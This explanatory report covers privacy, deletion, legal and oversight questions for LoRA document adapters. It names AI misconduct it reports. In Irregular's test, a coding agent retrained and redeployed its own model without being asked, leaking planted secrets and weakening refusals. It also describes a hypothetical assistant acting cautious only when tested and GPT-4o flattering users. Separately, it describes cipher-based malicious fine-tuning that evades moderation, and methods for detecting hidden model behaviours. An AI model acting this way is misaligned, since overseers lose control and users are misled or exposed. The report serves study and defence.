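Anyone who can question a model with a document adapter can try to extract the documents' contents, and the better the adapter works, the more often they succeed. A company can remove a document completely if that document has its own adapter. If several documents share an adapter, the dependable way to remove one is to train a new adapter on the rest. Techniques exist for erasing single facts from trained weights, but the facts often come back.

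### Permission to read

Suppose the pump company's archive also holds a price list for dealers, internal bulletins about known faults, and support emails with customers' names and addresses. In a document store, each file can carry a list of the people allowed to read it. The software checks that list before it puts a passage in the prompt, so a customer's question never brings up the dealer prices. An adapter trained on the whole archive has no such check, because its matrices act on every question in the same way, whoever asks. The company could train the model to refuse questions about prices, but the prices would still be in the weights, and an unusual question might get past the refusal.

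In *AdapterSwap*, Fleshman, Khan and colleagues (2024) move the permission check back to before the model answers. They group documents by who may read them and train one LoRA adapter per group. For each question, software ranks the adapters by how well their documents match the question, rules out those the user has no permission for, and attaches the best of the rest. A customer who asks for dealer prices then gets an answer from a model that never trained on the price list.

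The researchers tested this on about a million web pages from 21 sites, treating each site as a permission group. They gave the model the first half of a page and measured its perplexity on the second half:

$$\text{Perplexity}=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t\mid x_{<t})\Big)$$

Here $x_1$ to $x_T$ are the tokens of the second half, and $x_{<t}$ is all the text before token $t$. A perplexity of 4 means the model's predictions were on average as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely tokens, so lower is better.

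| Model | Correct adapter | Top-ranked adapter | Top-ranked adapter, correct one barred | Three top-ranked adapters combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | 2.9 | 4.2 | 16.1 | 14.4 |
| Gemma-7B | 1.7 | 3.1 | 68.0 | 1,456 |
| Llama-2-7B | 1.8 | 2.4 | 15.2 | 25.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.4 | 1.9 | 28.2 | 43.0 |

Perplexity rose sharply when the user had no access to the right adapter. Some of that rise may come from attaching an adapter for the wrong site, which can itself make predictions worse. The protection doesn't depend on the size of the rise, because the adapters in use weren't trained on the barred pages. But barring an adapter won't hide a page that was also in the base model's pre-training data.

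The last column of the table shows a practical problem. A service engineer may have permission to read the manuals, the bulletins and the price list, but combining the adapters for these documents works badly, as the merging tests showed. The engineer therefore gets one adapter at a time, and the ranking put the correct one first in only 69% to 81% of cases. Fleshman and colleagues also tested how well the model continued a document, which is easier to score than answers to questions but less like what the engineer needs.

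When permissions overlap, each combination of reader groups that may see a document can need its own adapter. Three groups have seven possible combinations, and ten have 1,023. If customers may see only their own orders, each customer needs an adapter. Figuerola Hurtado's rank-64 adapter is 413 megabytes, so 5,000 adapters of that size would take up about two terabytes to store a few lines of text per customer. Records like these belong in a document store. One adapter per group makes more sense for a handful of large collections with clearly separate readers, and only as long as nobody merges a restricted adapter into the base model that everyone uses.

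### Extraction

Restricting access to an adapter matters less if the adapter rarely reproduces its training text. Wang and Li (2025), in *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage*, found that LoRA models did little copying. They trained four sizes of GPT-2, an old OpenAI model, on scientific papers published after its release. After ten passes through the data, they had each model write 1,000 texts without giving it a subject. They then used a plagiarism detector to look for training passages that the model had copied, paraphrased or condensed.

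Wang and Li repeated each training sample up to 20 times while keeping the total amount of data the same. At 20 repetitions, the smallest fully fine-tuned model produced paraphrased training material in more than half of its texts. With rank-16 LoRA, the detector found almost nothing, whatever the model size or number of repetitions. A looser test scored how closely each text's meaning matched the nearest training passage, with 0.8 counting as a strong match. Most texts from the LoRA models scored around 0.4 to 0.5. Full fine-tuning did slightly better at the writing task, so LoRA may have copied less partly because it learned less.

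These results are reassuring about accidental copying, but they are limited evidence about whether a document adapter would leak, because nobody asked the models a question. An attacker who wants a customer's phone number will ask for it directly, and if the company generated training questions from its support emails, the adapter was trained on exactly that kind of request. Wang and Li also adapted only the attention layers, which store fewer facts than the feed-forward layers.

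Back and colleagues' phone-book tests come much closer to a real leak, because each question asked for the number listed under a given name. If the numbers had belonged to real people, the accuracy score would have been the leakage rate. A higher rank, more repetitions and more varied questions all improve recall, so they should also make a private value easier to extract. *Memorization in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2025) reports that memorisation increases with LoRA rank and then levels off, similar to the diminishing gains in recall that Back and colleagues saw.

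The simplest protection is to strip names, addresses and passwords from the documents before generating training data. The company can then test the adapter by asking for the removed values in several wordings. It should also ask for values it deliberately left in, such as a part number, to confirm that its questions would have exposed a leak.

### Membership inference

Sometimes it is enough for an attacker to learn that a text was in the training set. If the company trained on complaint letters, confirming that a particular letter was among them reveals that the customer complained. This kind of attack is called membership inference. It relies on the fact that a model usually gives a higher probability to text it trained on. A simple score for a text of $T$ tokens is

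$$s(x)=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[\log p_\theta(x_t\mid x_{<t})-\log p_0(x_t\mid x_{<t})\Big]$$

where $p_\theta$ is the probability with the adapter attached and $p_0$ is the base model's. The attacker guesses that every text above some threshold was in the training set.

*Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) explains why membership inference works better on fine-tuned models than on large pre-trained ones. Fine-tuning uses a much smaller dataset, often for several passes, so each text leaves a stronger trace. In pre-training, the model sees most texts too few times for them to leave a strong trace. Some apparent successes against pre-trained models came from differences between the test texts that were in the training data and those that weren't, which an attacker could have spotted without the model.

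Averaging log-probability over a whole text can hide strong evidence that an adapter was trained on it. If the adapter raises the log-probability of ten distinctive tokens in a 200-token letter by 2 each and leaves the rest unchanged, the average rises by only 0.1. *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (2026) describes an attack that scores short stretches of text instead. Against rank-32 LoRA, it identified 4.8% of the training texts while wrongly flagging 1% of other texts. The comparison attack identified 1.8%.

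Suppose an attacker tests 500 letters from the training set and 500 others. At those rates, the window-based attack flags 24 letters correctly and 5 wrongly. It misses most of the training letters, but when it flags one it is usually right. If the attacker instead tested 10,000 letters, of which only 100 were in the training set, the attack would flag about 5 correctly and 99 wrongly. The danger is therefore greatest for people whose letters the attacker already has reason to think were in the training set.

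The same work describes LoRA as meaningful protection with little downside, but adds that the protection depends on accepting a slightly less capable model. It cites a finding that LoRA is not a robust defence when the models being compared perform equally well. The comparison of forgetting between LoRA and full fine-tuning also had to be corrected for differences in performance.

The attack also needs token probabilities, which a customer can't see in an ordinary chat window but someone who obtains the adapter file can calculate. Document adapters train mostly on generated questions, so an attacker holding the original letter would have to guess how the generator rephrased it. That probably weakens the attack, though these measurements don't cover that case.

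### The cost of differential privacy

Differentially private training gives a mathematical limit on what anyone can infer about one document. In the usual method, the program caps how much each example can contribute to a training step and adds random noise to the total. The guarantee is

$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]+\delta$$

- $D$ and $D'$ are two training sets that differ by one document.
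- $M(D)$ is the adapter that training on $D$ produces, which varies because of the noise.
- $S$ is any set of outcomes, for example all adapters that make the model give a certain phone number.
- $\varepsilon$ sets the strength of the protection, with smaller values being stricter.
- $\delta$ is a small allowance for failure, such as one in 100,000.

Engineers usually have to measure how much the noise reduces accuracy, but for closed-book recall, much of the loss follows from the definition of differential privacy. Suppose only one support email contains a customer's ten-digit phone number. An adapter trained without the email could only guess the number, with a chance of one in ten billion. At $\varepsilon=8$, a fairly loose setting, $e^{\varepsilon}$ is about 2,981, so an adapter trained with the email can give the number with a probability of at most about three in ten million, plus $\delta$.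 The same limit applies to an arbitrary part number that appears in only one manual, so the guarantee rules out the recall that the company trained the adapter for.

The company might apply the guarantee to single training examples instead of whole documents, but that would overstate how well the documents are protected. If the generator writes three questions about the phone number, the factor for the three together becomes $e^{24}$, or about 26 billion. The upper limit on the probability of a leak is then above 100%.

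Differential privacy is better suited to patterns that many documents share. The company could use it to train an adapter on thousands of support emails, so that the model learns which faults customers commonly report without learning who reported them.

### Private values in a model that an agent retrained

Careful preparation of the training data doesn't help if software later assembles a different training set on its own. *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, published in September 2026 by the AI security lab Irregular, describes a test in which this happened. The same open-weight model powered an application and the coding agent that maintained it. According to TechRadar's *Irregular AI lab spots agents switching models without humans instruction*, this was a Qwen model from Alibaba.

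The application translated plain-language requests into kelp, a query language the researchers had invented, and at first it got none of the held-out requests right. The researchers told the agent that users were getting wrong answers and asked it to fix this. They didn't mention training or replacing the model, but the agent had access to the weights, the training tools and the means to deploy a new version. The agent identified the model as the source of the problem, fine-tuned a new version, and deployed it to run both the application and future copies of the agent.

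TechRadar reports that Irregular planted six invented private values in the fine-tuning data. The new model reproduced three of them: an API key (a password that lets one program use another), an email address and a home address. TechRadar describes the other three only as unique strings, so the result should not be read as a leak rate of one half. It shows that a retrained model can give out private values without access to the file they came from. Every service that used the shared model then had the same problem. Irregular also found that this kind of retraining can remove a refusal the model had learned.

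The agents were more likely to propose fine-tuning when they had training tools and weights, and less likely when the application offered a clear fix elsewhere. Capable models proposed it even when nothing in the task hinted at it, but they were less reliable at completing the whole update. The controlled experiment gave the agent everything it needed, so it doesn't show how often such retraining happens in ordinary companies. For the pump company, the fairly narrow lesson about leaks is that an agent that can both read the support emails and train the model can move private text from a store that checks permissions into weights that have no such checks.

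### Deleting a document

Suppose a supplier withdraws permission to use its manual. The company first has to delete the file, the questions and summaries generated from it, and any teacher-model probabilities saved for distillation. Otherwise, the next training run will teach the model the manual again. What the company does about the current model depends on how it trained the adapter.

If the manual has its own adapter, the company detaches the adapter and deletes it and its backups. The base model was frozen during training, so it contains nothing from that run.

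If the company merged this adapter into the base model but kept $A$ and $B$, it can remove the adapter by subtracting the correction from the merged weights. If it also compressed the merged weights to four bits, the rounding errors are larger, so it is better to start from a clean copy of the base model and merge back any other adapters it wants to keep. The company should delete $A$ and $B$ afterwards, because anyone who has them and the base model can restore what it removed.

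When the manual shares an adapter with other documents, the company can't subtract the manual without subtracting the others too. Training adjusts the same entries of $A$ and $B$ for all of them, so the company has to train a new adapter from the base model on the remaining documents. It also has to find the training questions that drew on more than one document. The question about pumping oil with a KP-40 combined the pump's manual with the parts list, so a model trained on it would still learn about the seal's weakness even if the company had removed the parts list. The company can only find such questions if it recorded every source document for each training example.

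Splitting the collection among several adapters makes removal easier, because AdapterSwap retrains only the adapter that learned the removed documents. When Fleshman and colleagues did this, perplexity on those documents rose from 2.9 to 13.4 for Falcon-7B and from 1.4 to 15.4 for Mistral-7B. They calculate that retraining one adapter can take as little as one-eightieth of the computation needed to train on the whole collection. Smaller groups of documents made each retraining faster, while total training time stayed roughly the same. If the pump company split a hundred manuals evenly among ten adapters, it could delete one manual by retraining on the other nine in its group, but its software would have to choose among ten adapters for every question.

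Monthly updates to a single model are the hardest case. After three updates, a weight matrix is

$$W_3=W_0+\Delta_1+\Delta_2+\Delta_3$$

where $W_0$ is the original matrix and each $\Delta$ is one month's correction. Subtracting $\Delta_1$ doesn't give a model that never learned January's documents. Training computed $\Delta_2$ for a model that already contained $\Delta_1$, so the remaining corrections may not work properly without it. They may also contain some of January's material. If the company replayed January's questions in February to prevent forgetting, it taught them again. A penalty that kept the model's answers close to those of the January version would have had a similar effect.

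The company therefore has to go back to the last copy saved before the document was added and repeat every later update without it. For a manual added in March, that means ten updates by the end of the year. The company can't rely on later training to erase the document, because that training weakens earlier material unevenly. Souly and colleagues found that even planted backdoors faded only gradually.

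### Unlearning

Unlearning methods try to make a model behave as if it had never trained on certain data, without the cost of retraining. A simple method raises the loss on the unwanted material and keeps it low on everything else:

$$L=L_{\text{keep}}-\lambda L_{\text{forget}}$$

Minimising $L$ increases the loss on the data to forget, $L_{\text{forget}}$, by an amount that depends on $\lambda$. If the company wants to remove the KP-40's seal number, this training makes "7731-C" a less probable answer. But the model may just learn to give some other answer to such questions, while the connection between the pump and its seal stays in the weights. The test score would then be good, but a differently worded question could still produce the number.

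Deeb and Roger (2024) tested whether unlearning removes facts from a model's weights in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* They applied unlearning to a set of facts from pre-training, then fine-tuned the model on some of those facts and asked about the others, which could not be inferred from the first group. Accuracy on the others returned to 88% of its level before unlearning. Deeb and Roger suggest that unlearning can look more robust when tested on facts learned in a later round of fine-tuning, so facts in an adapter may be easier to remove permanently.

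Compression can also restore facts that a model had unlearned. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024), Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues examined unlearning methods that try to preserve a model's general abilities. The models kept 21% of the unwanted knowledge on average, and 83% after compression to four bits per weight. They argue that these methods change the weights so little that rounding often returns them to the values they had before unlearning. A company that compresses a model after unlearning would need to repeat its tests on the compressed version.

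Neither study worked with document adapters, so their percentages are only a rough guide. Fleshman and colleagues object more generally that no method of editing knowledge in existing weights can guarantee the complete removal of a training example. For an adapter trained on a few dozen manuals, retraining takes hours and avoids this uncertainty. Unlearning would save the most work if the company had updated a model many times without keeping earlier copies, but then the company would have no clean version to compare the result with.

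### Personal data

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) can legally require a company to delete personal data, such as a customer's name and address in a support email, though not facts like the KP-40's service interval. Article 17 lets people demand erasure in certain cases, for instance when the company no longer needs the data or when it relied on consent that the person has withdrawn. Exceptions include data needed for legal claims. The company normally has one month to respond.

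Deleting the email from the archive is easy. Whether the company also has to change the adapter depends on whether the adapter still counts as containing personal data. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, concluded in Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024, that a trained model is not always anonymous. A model counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could obtain personal data from it, directly or through queries, given all the means someone is reasonably likely to use. Authorities assess this case by case, and the Board lists resistance to membership inference and to regurgitation of training data as relevant evidence.

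Under the opinion, a model can't count as anonymous if it is designed to reply with personal data from its training when someone asks about a particular person. An adapter that lets staff ask what a certain customer reported last spring fits this description closely. The status of an adapter trained on manuals that happen to mention two technicians is less clear, and the company could use the results of extraction tests to argue that the adapter is anonymous.

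If a developer trained a model on unlawfully processed personal data, the Board says authorities can order the developer to erase the data or, where proportionate, the model itself. With separate adapters, the developer should have much less to delete, since the unlawful material might be confined to one small file.

### Copyright in the weights

Two courts reached opposite conclusions in November 2025 about whether a model's weights can contain copies of protected works. In Munich, the music rights society GEMA sued OpenAI over song lyrics. Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* explains that simple prompts, such as asking for a song's refrain, were enough to get the lyrics from the model. Both sides agreed that OpenAI had trained on the lyrics, and the court ruled out coincidence because the texts were long and complex.

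The court held that the lyrics were "reproducibly fixed in the models" (translation by the law firm Taylor Wessing, 2025) and that the details of how memorisation works didn't matter. GEMA therefore didn't have to identify which numbers in the model stored a song. Meese (2025) reports in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI* that both the lyrics memorised in the model and those in its replies counted as reproductions. A copyright exception for text and data mining covered the preparation of the training data but not the training itself. According to the law firm CMS, the court also rejected OpenAI's argument that users alone were responsible for the model's output.

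The Decoder's *German court deepens the split on AI and copyright* reports that the High Court in London rejected the picture agency Getty Images' claim that Stability AI's image generator was an "infringing copy", because the model's weights do not contain or reproduce the images. The Decoder sees a direct contradiction between this ruling and the Munich one. The two courts do disagree on how to regard weights, but different evidence may explain part of the difference between the rulings, since the model in the Munich case returned long texts in response to plain requests. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, an American court took neither position and, as Taylor Wessing notes, considered memorisation only as a possible source of harm to the market for the books.

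The Munich and London rulings both came from courts of first instance. Meese considered an appeal by OpenAI very likely, and the same Munich chamber had a similar case pending, brought by GEMA against the music generator Suno over compositions. Until higher courts settle the matter, a company that operates in both countries would be wise to plan for the stricter Munich ruling.

The pump company can train on its own manuals without this worry if it owns the rights to them. The risk comes from texts that belong to others, such as a supplier's handbook or an industry standard. Copyright generally protects wording, not bare facts, so an adapter trained to answer "5,000 operating hours" carries less legal risk than one that can recite the page. Training on short factual answers makes recitation less likely than training on the original text or close rewrites, but the company still needs permission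 or a legal exception to copy the handbook while it prepares the training data.

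## How can an updated model be checked, and who is responsible for it?

A company that trains documents into a LoRA adapter can freeze the file, test it, and release exactly what it tested. But if software trains or merges adapters automatically, customers may use a model that nobody has tested. Inspecting the update itself can often reveal the subject of the training, but nobody has shown that it can find a single wrong fact in a broad collection. Under EU law, a company that trains a few manuals into another developer's model almost never becomes the provider of that model, though it can become the provider of a high-risk system that uses the model.

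### When a safety test expires

Oxford AIGI argues that safety tests expire when a model learns during deployment. The argument has four steps:

1. An evaluator tests a model and writes a report. The report describes what users get, because the developer then releases the same model.
2. If the model learns while in service, its weights change after the test.
3. These changes can affect what the evaluator tested, because nothing separates the weights behind refusals from the others.
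4. The report therefore describes an earlier model, and it becomes less reliable as the model keeps learning.

The post illustrates this with CodeBot, an imaginary coding assistant that learns from its users' reactions. CodeBot gets better at exploiting software flaws by discussing them with security researchers. Users who object to a refusal often have a legitimate reason, so training gradually rewards giving in. CodeBot might also learn to behave more cautiously when a conversation resembles a test. If a model also learns from the test conversations, constant retesting may teach it to pass tests without becoming safer.

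The third step is based on scenarios rather than measurements, though the mixed results of refusal tests with LoRA support it. An old report may still be accurate after an update, but the company can't know until it tests the model again.

An ordinary document adapter stays the same while customers use it, so the second step doesn't apply. The pump company can train September's adapter, freeze it, test it with the base model and release that file. It can also record a hash, a short code computed from the file that changes if the file is altered, and set the server to load only files with an approved hash. The test has to use the same base model, compression and system prompt as the live service, so that it tests the model customers will use.

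The conclusion therefore holds fully only for updates that nobody freezes and tests. Examples are a service that trains overnight on each day's customer emails, a hypernetwork that makes an adapter in under a second, and an agent that retrains its own model, as in Irregular's experiment. Oxford AIGI expects that the leading models won't learn this way for some time.

Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues point out that prompts and stored memories also let a system's behaviour change after release, so freezing the adapter doesn't rule out further changes. The forum post *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* argues that safety training currently has the advantage of being the last change to a model, and that learning in deployment removes this advantage. Training a document adapter also removes it, even if the adapter is then frozen, because this training comes after safety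 training.

### Too many combinations to test

Testing each file works when the software attaches one adapter at a time, but Back and colleagues merged three for each question. With one adapter for each of 99 documents, the number of possible sets of three is

$$\binom{99}{3}=\frac{99\times 98\times 97}{3\times 2\times 1}=156{,}849.$$

Suppose the company collects 400 answers for each set, as Rao and colleagues did for each version of their adapter, and each answer takes one second. Testing every set would take almost two years on one machine. Adding a hundredth adapter would create another 4,851 sets. Testing only the 99 separate adapters would not cover the new weights that merging creates.

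The company could test a random sample instead. If 300 random sets all pass, it can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all sets would fail, since $0.99^{300}$ is about 0.05. But 1% of all sets is still more than 1,500. Customers also ask some questions much more often than others, so it makes more sense to test the sets the software uses most. The simplest solution is to attach only the best-matching adapter, which needs 99 tests. In the tests with hundreds of documents, this also gave better answers than merging adapters.

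### Drift limits, logs and rollback

For models that keep changing, Oxford AIGI proposes limits on drift with automatic retesting, logs of what the model learned, and a separation between stable and changeable parts. It also suggests that regulators monitor models continuously instead of approving them once. It describes all of these ideas as undeveloped.

A drift limit needs a way to measure drift. One option is to compare the model's output probabilities with and without the adapter on $n$ fixed prompts:

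$$D=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big(p_0(\cdot\mid q_i)\;\Big\|\;p_\theta(\cdot\mid q_i)\Big)$$

Here $q_i$ is a prompt, $p_0$ is the base model's next-token distribution, and $p_\theta$ is the distribution with the adapter. The prompts should be unrelated to pumps, because the adapter is supposed to change answers about pumps.

The average divergence, $D$, can be small even if the model now responds quite differently to one prompt. If the divergence is 0.001 on 999 prompts and 5 on the last one, $D$ is only 0.006. The company should therefore also limit the largest single divergence. Neither limit would catch a backdoor whose trigger isn't in the prompts. A large divergence might be an improvement, so the company should treat exceeding either limit as a reason to retest. The closest published proposal, *STABLE*, checks updates for forgetting, not safety.

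A useful log records each adapter's hash, base model, source documents, training settings and test results. It also records which adapter was attached for each answer. If a customer reports a wrong service interval, the company can trace the figure to its source document and find other customers who may have received it.

In a staged release, a new version first answers only a small share of questions. This works best for busy services. If a service receives 10,000 questions a day, a 1% share is 100 questions, and a fault that affects one answer in a thousand would appear about once every ten days. At 100 questions a day, the new version would answer just one, so the pump company would learn more from having its staff use the new adapter for a week.

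Rollback is easy if the adapter is separate from the base model and the company has kept the previous version. Being able to roll back matters because tests miss problems. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had started to flatter users. The company later explained that its tests before release had looked good but none had specifically measured flattery.

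The company should also retest after changing the base model, the compression, or the rule for choosing adapters. It will probably have to run these tests itself. According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), outside testing depends on developers' voluntary cooperation, and testers often get little time.

### Reading the update from the model's internal state

Behavioural tests cover only the questions that someone thought to ask. Another approach is to look for traces of the training inside the model. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran a base model and its fine-tuned version on the same 10,000 random web texts. For each of the first five token positions $j$, they computed the average difference in the middle layer:

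$$\bar\delta_j=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(h^{\text{tuned}}_{n,j}-h^{\text{base}}_{n,j}\right)$$

- $h_{n,j}$ is the list of numbers that represents token $j$ of text $n$ in that layer.
- $N$ is the number of texts.

They then translated this average into the tokens it most resembled. They also added it to the model's internal state as the model wrote. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the tokens included "culinary". With the average added, the model answered a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist with text about cakes.

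GPT-5 received these results and could also put five prompts to both models. It identified the broad purpose of the training for 30 of 33 models. Without the internal results, it did so for only 39% of the models, even with 50 prompts. It was much worse at details, scoring at least 4 out of 5 for just 30% of the models.

Minder and colleagues suspect that the traces come from overfitting. If every training text is about cakes, a model can lower its loss by always making text about cakes more likely. Adding an equal amount of unrelated text hid the traces so well that GPT-5 could no longer reliably identify the subject. Broad training in the style of a chat assistant left little or no trace, and training on a realistic specialist domain left a partial one. The pump company therefore faces a trade-off, because adding ordinary web pages helps stop a model from bringing up the new facts where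 they don't belong but can also hide the traces.

Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, had more success with mixed data by comparing the two models' logits. For each token $v$ and context $x$, they computed

$$\Delta^v(x)=\ell^v_{\text{tuned}}(x)-\ell^v_{\text{base}}(x),$$

where $\ell$ is the logit. They listed the tokens with the largest increases at each position in ordinary text, then counted which appeared most often. This beat the method of Minder and colleagues at every mixture they tried, including one with twice as much unrelated text as training text. It also separated the two subjects of a model trained on both baking and code comments. On a model with many implanted biases, it found about a third of them.

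For an adapter trained on pump manuals, these methods would probably produce words like "seal" and "valve", which only identify a topic the company already knows. The company needs to know whether the adapter contains a false service interval, and a single number is unlikely to stand out among the tokens that training made more probable everywhere.

More elaborate methods search for individual features, which are directions in the model's internal state that represent recognisable concepts. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, isolated the features responsible for new behaviour in 10 narrowly trained models. But *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) found that having a language model compare the two models' answers worked about as well as a feature-based method. Both approaches found real side effects of the training but missed one model's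 implanted assumption that its users were women. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that it is hard to tell whether a feature in a fine-tuned model came from the fine-tuning.

*W2T* (2026) uses only an adapter's LoRA weights to predict attributes of the training data and the adapter's accuracy on its task. This could help sort a large library of adapters, but it doesn't list the facts an adapter contains.

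### Training a model to describe its update

Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, trained a second LoRA adapter that makes a fine-tuned model describe what its training changed. They made thousands of small adapters with known contents, attached the second adapter to each in turn, and trained it to give the right description. They could then attach it to an adapter it had not been trained on and ask the model what it had learned.

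In one experiment, each small adapter made the model mention a particular topic only after a secret code. In another, each adapter was trained on 100 differently written news stories about one event, and the model had to give the headline. The method did well in both experiments, but an adapter trained for one was almost useless in the other. The method also failed to recover any secret code in 100 attempts on any of the five models.

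The news experiment is the closest of these to document learning, but the stories used to train each adapter all shared one headline. A collection of manuals contains thousands of separate facts and has no headline to recover.

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) extended the method to a 70-billion-parameter model and a wider range of behaviours. They tested it on 56 models that other researchers had trained to behave badly and to deny it. Given ten guesses, an investigating agent identified the hidden behaviour more often with the new tool than with any earlier one. But the method raises many false alarms. A model that has none of the behaviours from the tool's training tends to describe one of them anyway.

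A company is more likely to worry about accidental changes than implanted ones. Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, collected 213 public adapters, most of them made for other purposes, and measured how each one changed the model's answers to 1,523 harmful prompts. They then trained a describing adapter to report whether the model had become safer, riskier or neither in a given category, such as fraud. On new models and new categories, it was only slightly better than always giving the most common answer:

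| Method and test | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Minder and colleagues: broad purpose of 33 models | 91% | 39% from prompting alone |
| Goel and colleagues: hidden topic, Qwen3-4B | 4.76 out of 5 | 1.38 from 20 ordinary questions |
| Goel and colleagues: news headline, Qwen3-4B | 4.22 out of 5 | 1.00 from asking the model directly |
| Shenoy and colleagues: hidden behaviour of 56 models | 59% | 53% with the next-best tool |
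| Yoshida and colleagues: change in safety, Qwen3-14B | 56.3% | 48.4% for the most common answer |
| Yoshida and colleagues: change in safety, Gemma-3-12B | 51.9% | 51.0% for the most common answer |

None of these experiments tested whether a method can find one false or harmful item in a broad document collection. The pump company could use the methods to screen an adapter from an outside supplier, since an unexpected subject would be a warning sign. For its own adapters, it can learn more about the contents from the training log and more about the behaviour from direct tests.

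### Checks by the model's developer

If the company fine-tunes a closed model through a developer's service, the developer can run its own checks. When OpenAI opened GPT-3.5 Turbo to customer fine-tuning in 2023, it said it screened the training data with moderation tools. In 2024, it said it also ran automated safety tests on customers' fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o.

Screening data can miss an attack called covert malicious fine-tuning, in which a customer first teaches the model a cipher with harmless text, then trains it on harmful requests and answers written in that cipher. A moderation tool may find nothing wrong with either dataset, and the finished model behaves normally in plain language. Shenoy and colleagues made nine such models. In 57.8% of runs, at least one of their method's five guesses was a correct description, and this happened at least once for seven of the nine models.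 The method revealed that the model had stopped refusing harmful requests, but not that this happened only when the requests were in cipher.

These checks are designed to detect abuse, not mistakes about pumps. A developer has no way of knowing that the KP-40's correct service interval is 8,000 hours. If the company runs an open-weight model on its own computers, the developer doesn't run even these safety checks, so the company would have to run similar ones itself.

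### When a modifier becomes the provider

The EU's AI Act places duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model, such as documenting it and publishing a summary of its training data. The European Commission counts a model as general-purpose if its training took more than $10^{23}$ arithmetic operations and it can generate language or can generate images or video from text. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines also cover when someone who modifies such a model becomes a provider (European Commission, 2025). According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, this happens only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original model.

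Engineers commonly estimate training computation as

$$C\approx 6ND,$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of tokens. The 6 stands for about two operations per parameter to process each token and four to work out how to change the weights. For a model with eight billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, and a document update on 100 million tokens, this gives:

| | Tokens | Operations |
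|---|---|---|
| Original training | 15 trillion | $7.2\times10^{23}$ |
| Threshold of one third | 5 trillion | $2.4\times10^{23}$ |
| Document update | 100 million | $4.8\times10^{18}$ |

The update uses 1/50,000 of the computation set as the threshold. Ten passes over the text would raise this to 1/5,000. LoRA needs somewhat less computation than this formula assumes. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold becomes a third of $10^{23}$ operations, or a third of $10^{25}$ for models that the Act classes as posing systemic risk, according to the law firm Freshfields. Even the lower of these is about 7,000 times the computation used by the update.

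A company that crossed the threshold would normally have duties only for its modification. But if the model had systemic risk, the company would have to meet all the systemic-risk obligations, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. The threshold doesn't apply to the original developer, whose own later fine-tuning always counts as part of the same model, according to *EU Commission* (2025), a summary by the law firm Orrick. A developer that trained the pump manuals into its own model would therefore remain the provider, however small the update was.

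A Commission spokesperson told The Stack that the threshold is high because many European businesses modify existing models and shouldn't face undue burdens for small changes. Staying under the threshold determines who has to document the model, but it isn't evidence that the modified model is safe, because computation is a poor measure of risk. The guidelines are meant to identify significant changes in a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, yet a single pass over harmless data has been enough to weaken a model's refusals.

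### Updates to high-risk systems

The AI Act has separate rules for AI systems, the finished products that use a model. A support assistant that answers questions about pumps would not normally be high-risk. It could be if a water company used it as a safety component that decides when to shut down pumps in the public supply.

For high-risk systems, responsibility depends on the kind of change rather than the amount of computation. The Act defines a substantial modification as a change after release that the provider did not plan for in its original assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance or changes its intended purpose. Under Article 25, anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider, as does anyone who makes an ordinary system high-risk by changing its purpose. If the water company did either to the pump maker's assistant, it would take over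 the provider's duties, and the pump maker would have to cooperate with it.

These duties don't apply yet because an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists, such as water supply, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery.

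Under Article 43, changes to a system that continues to learn after release don't count as a substantial modification if the provider set them out in advance in its original assessment and technical documentation. A provider could use this rule for monthly adapters by specifying which documents it will add, which tests each adapter must pass and how far the model may drift. Specifying the changes in advance would be much harder for a system that trains every night on whatever customers wrote that day.
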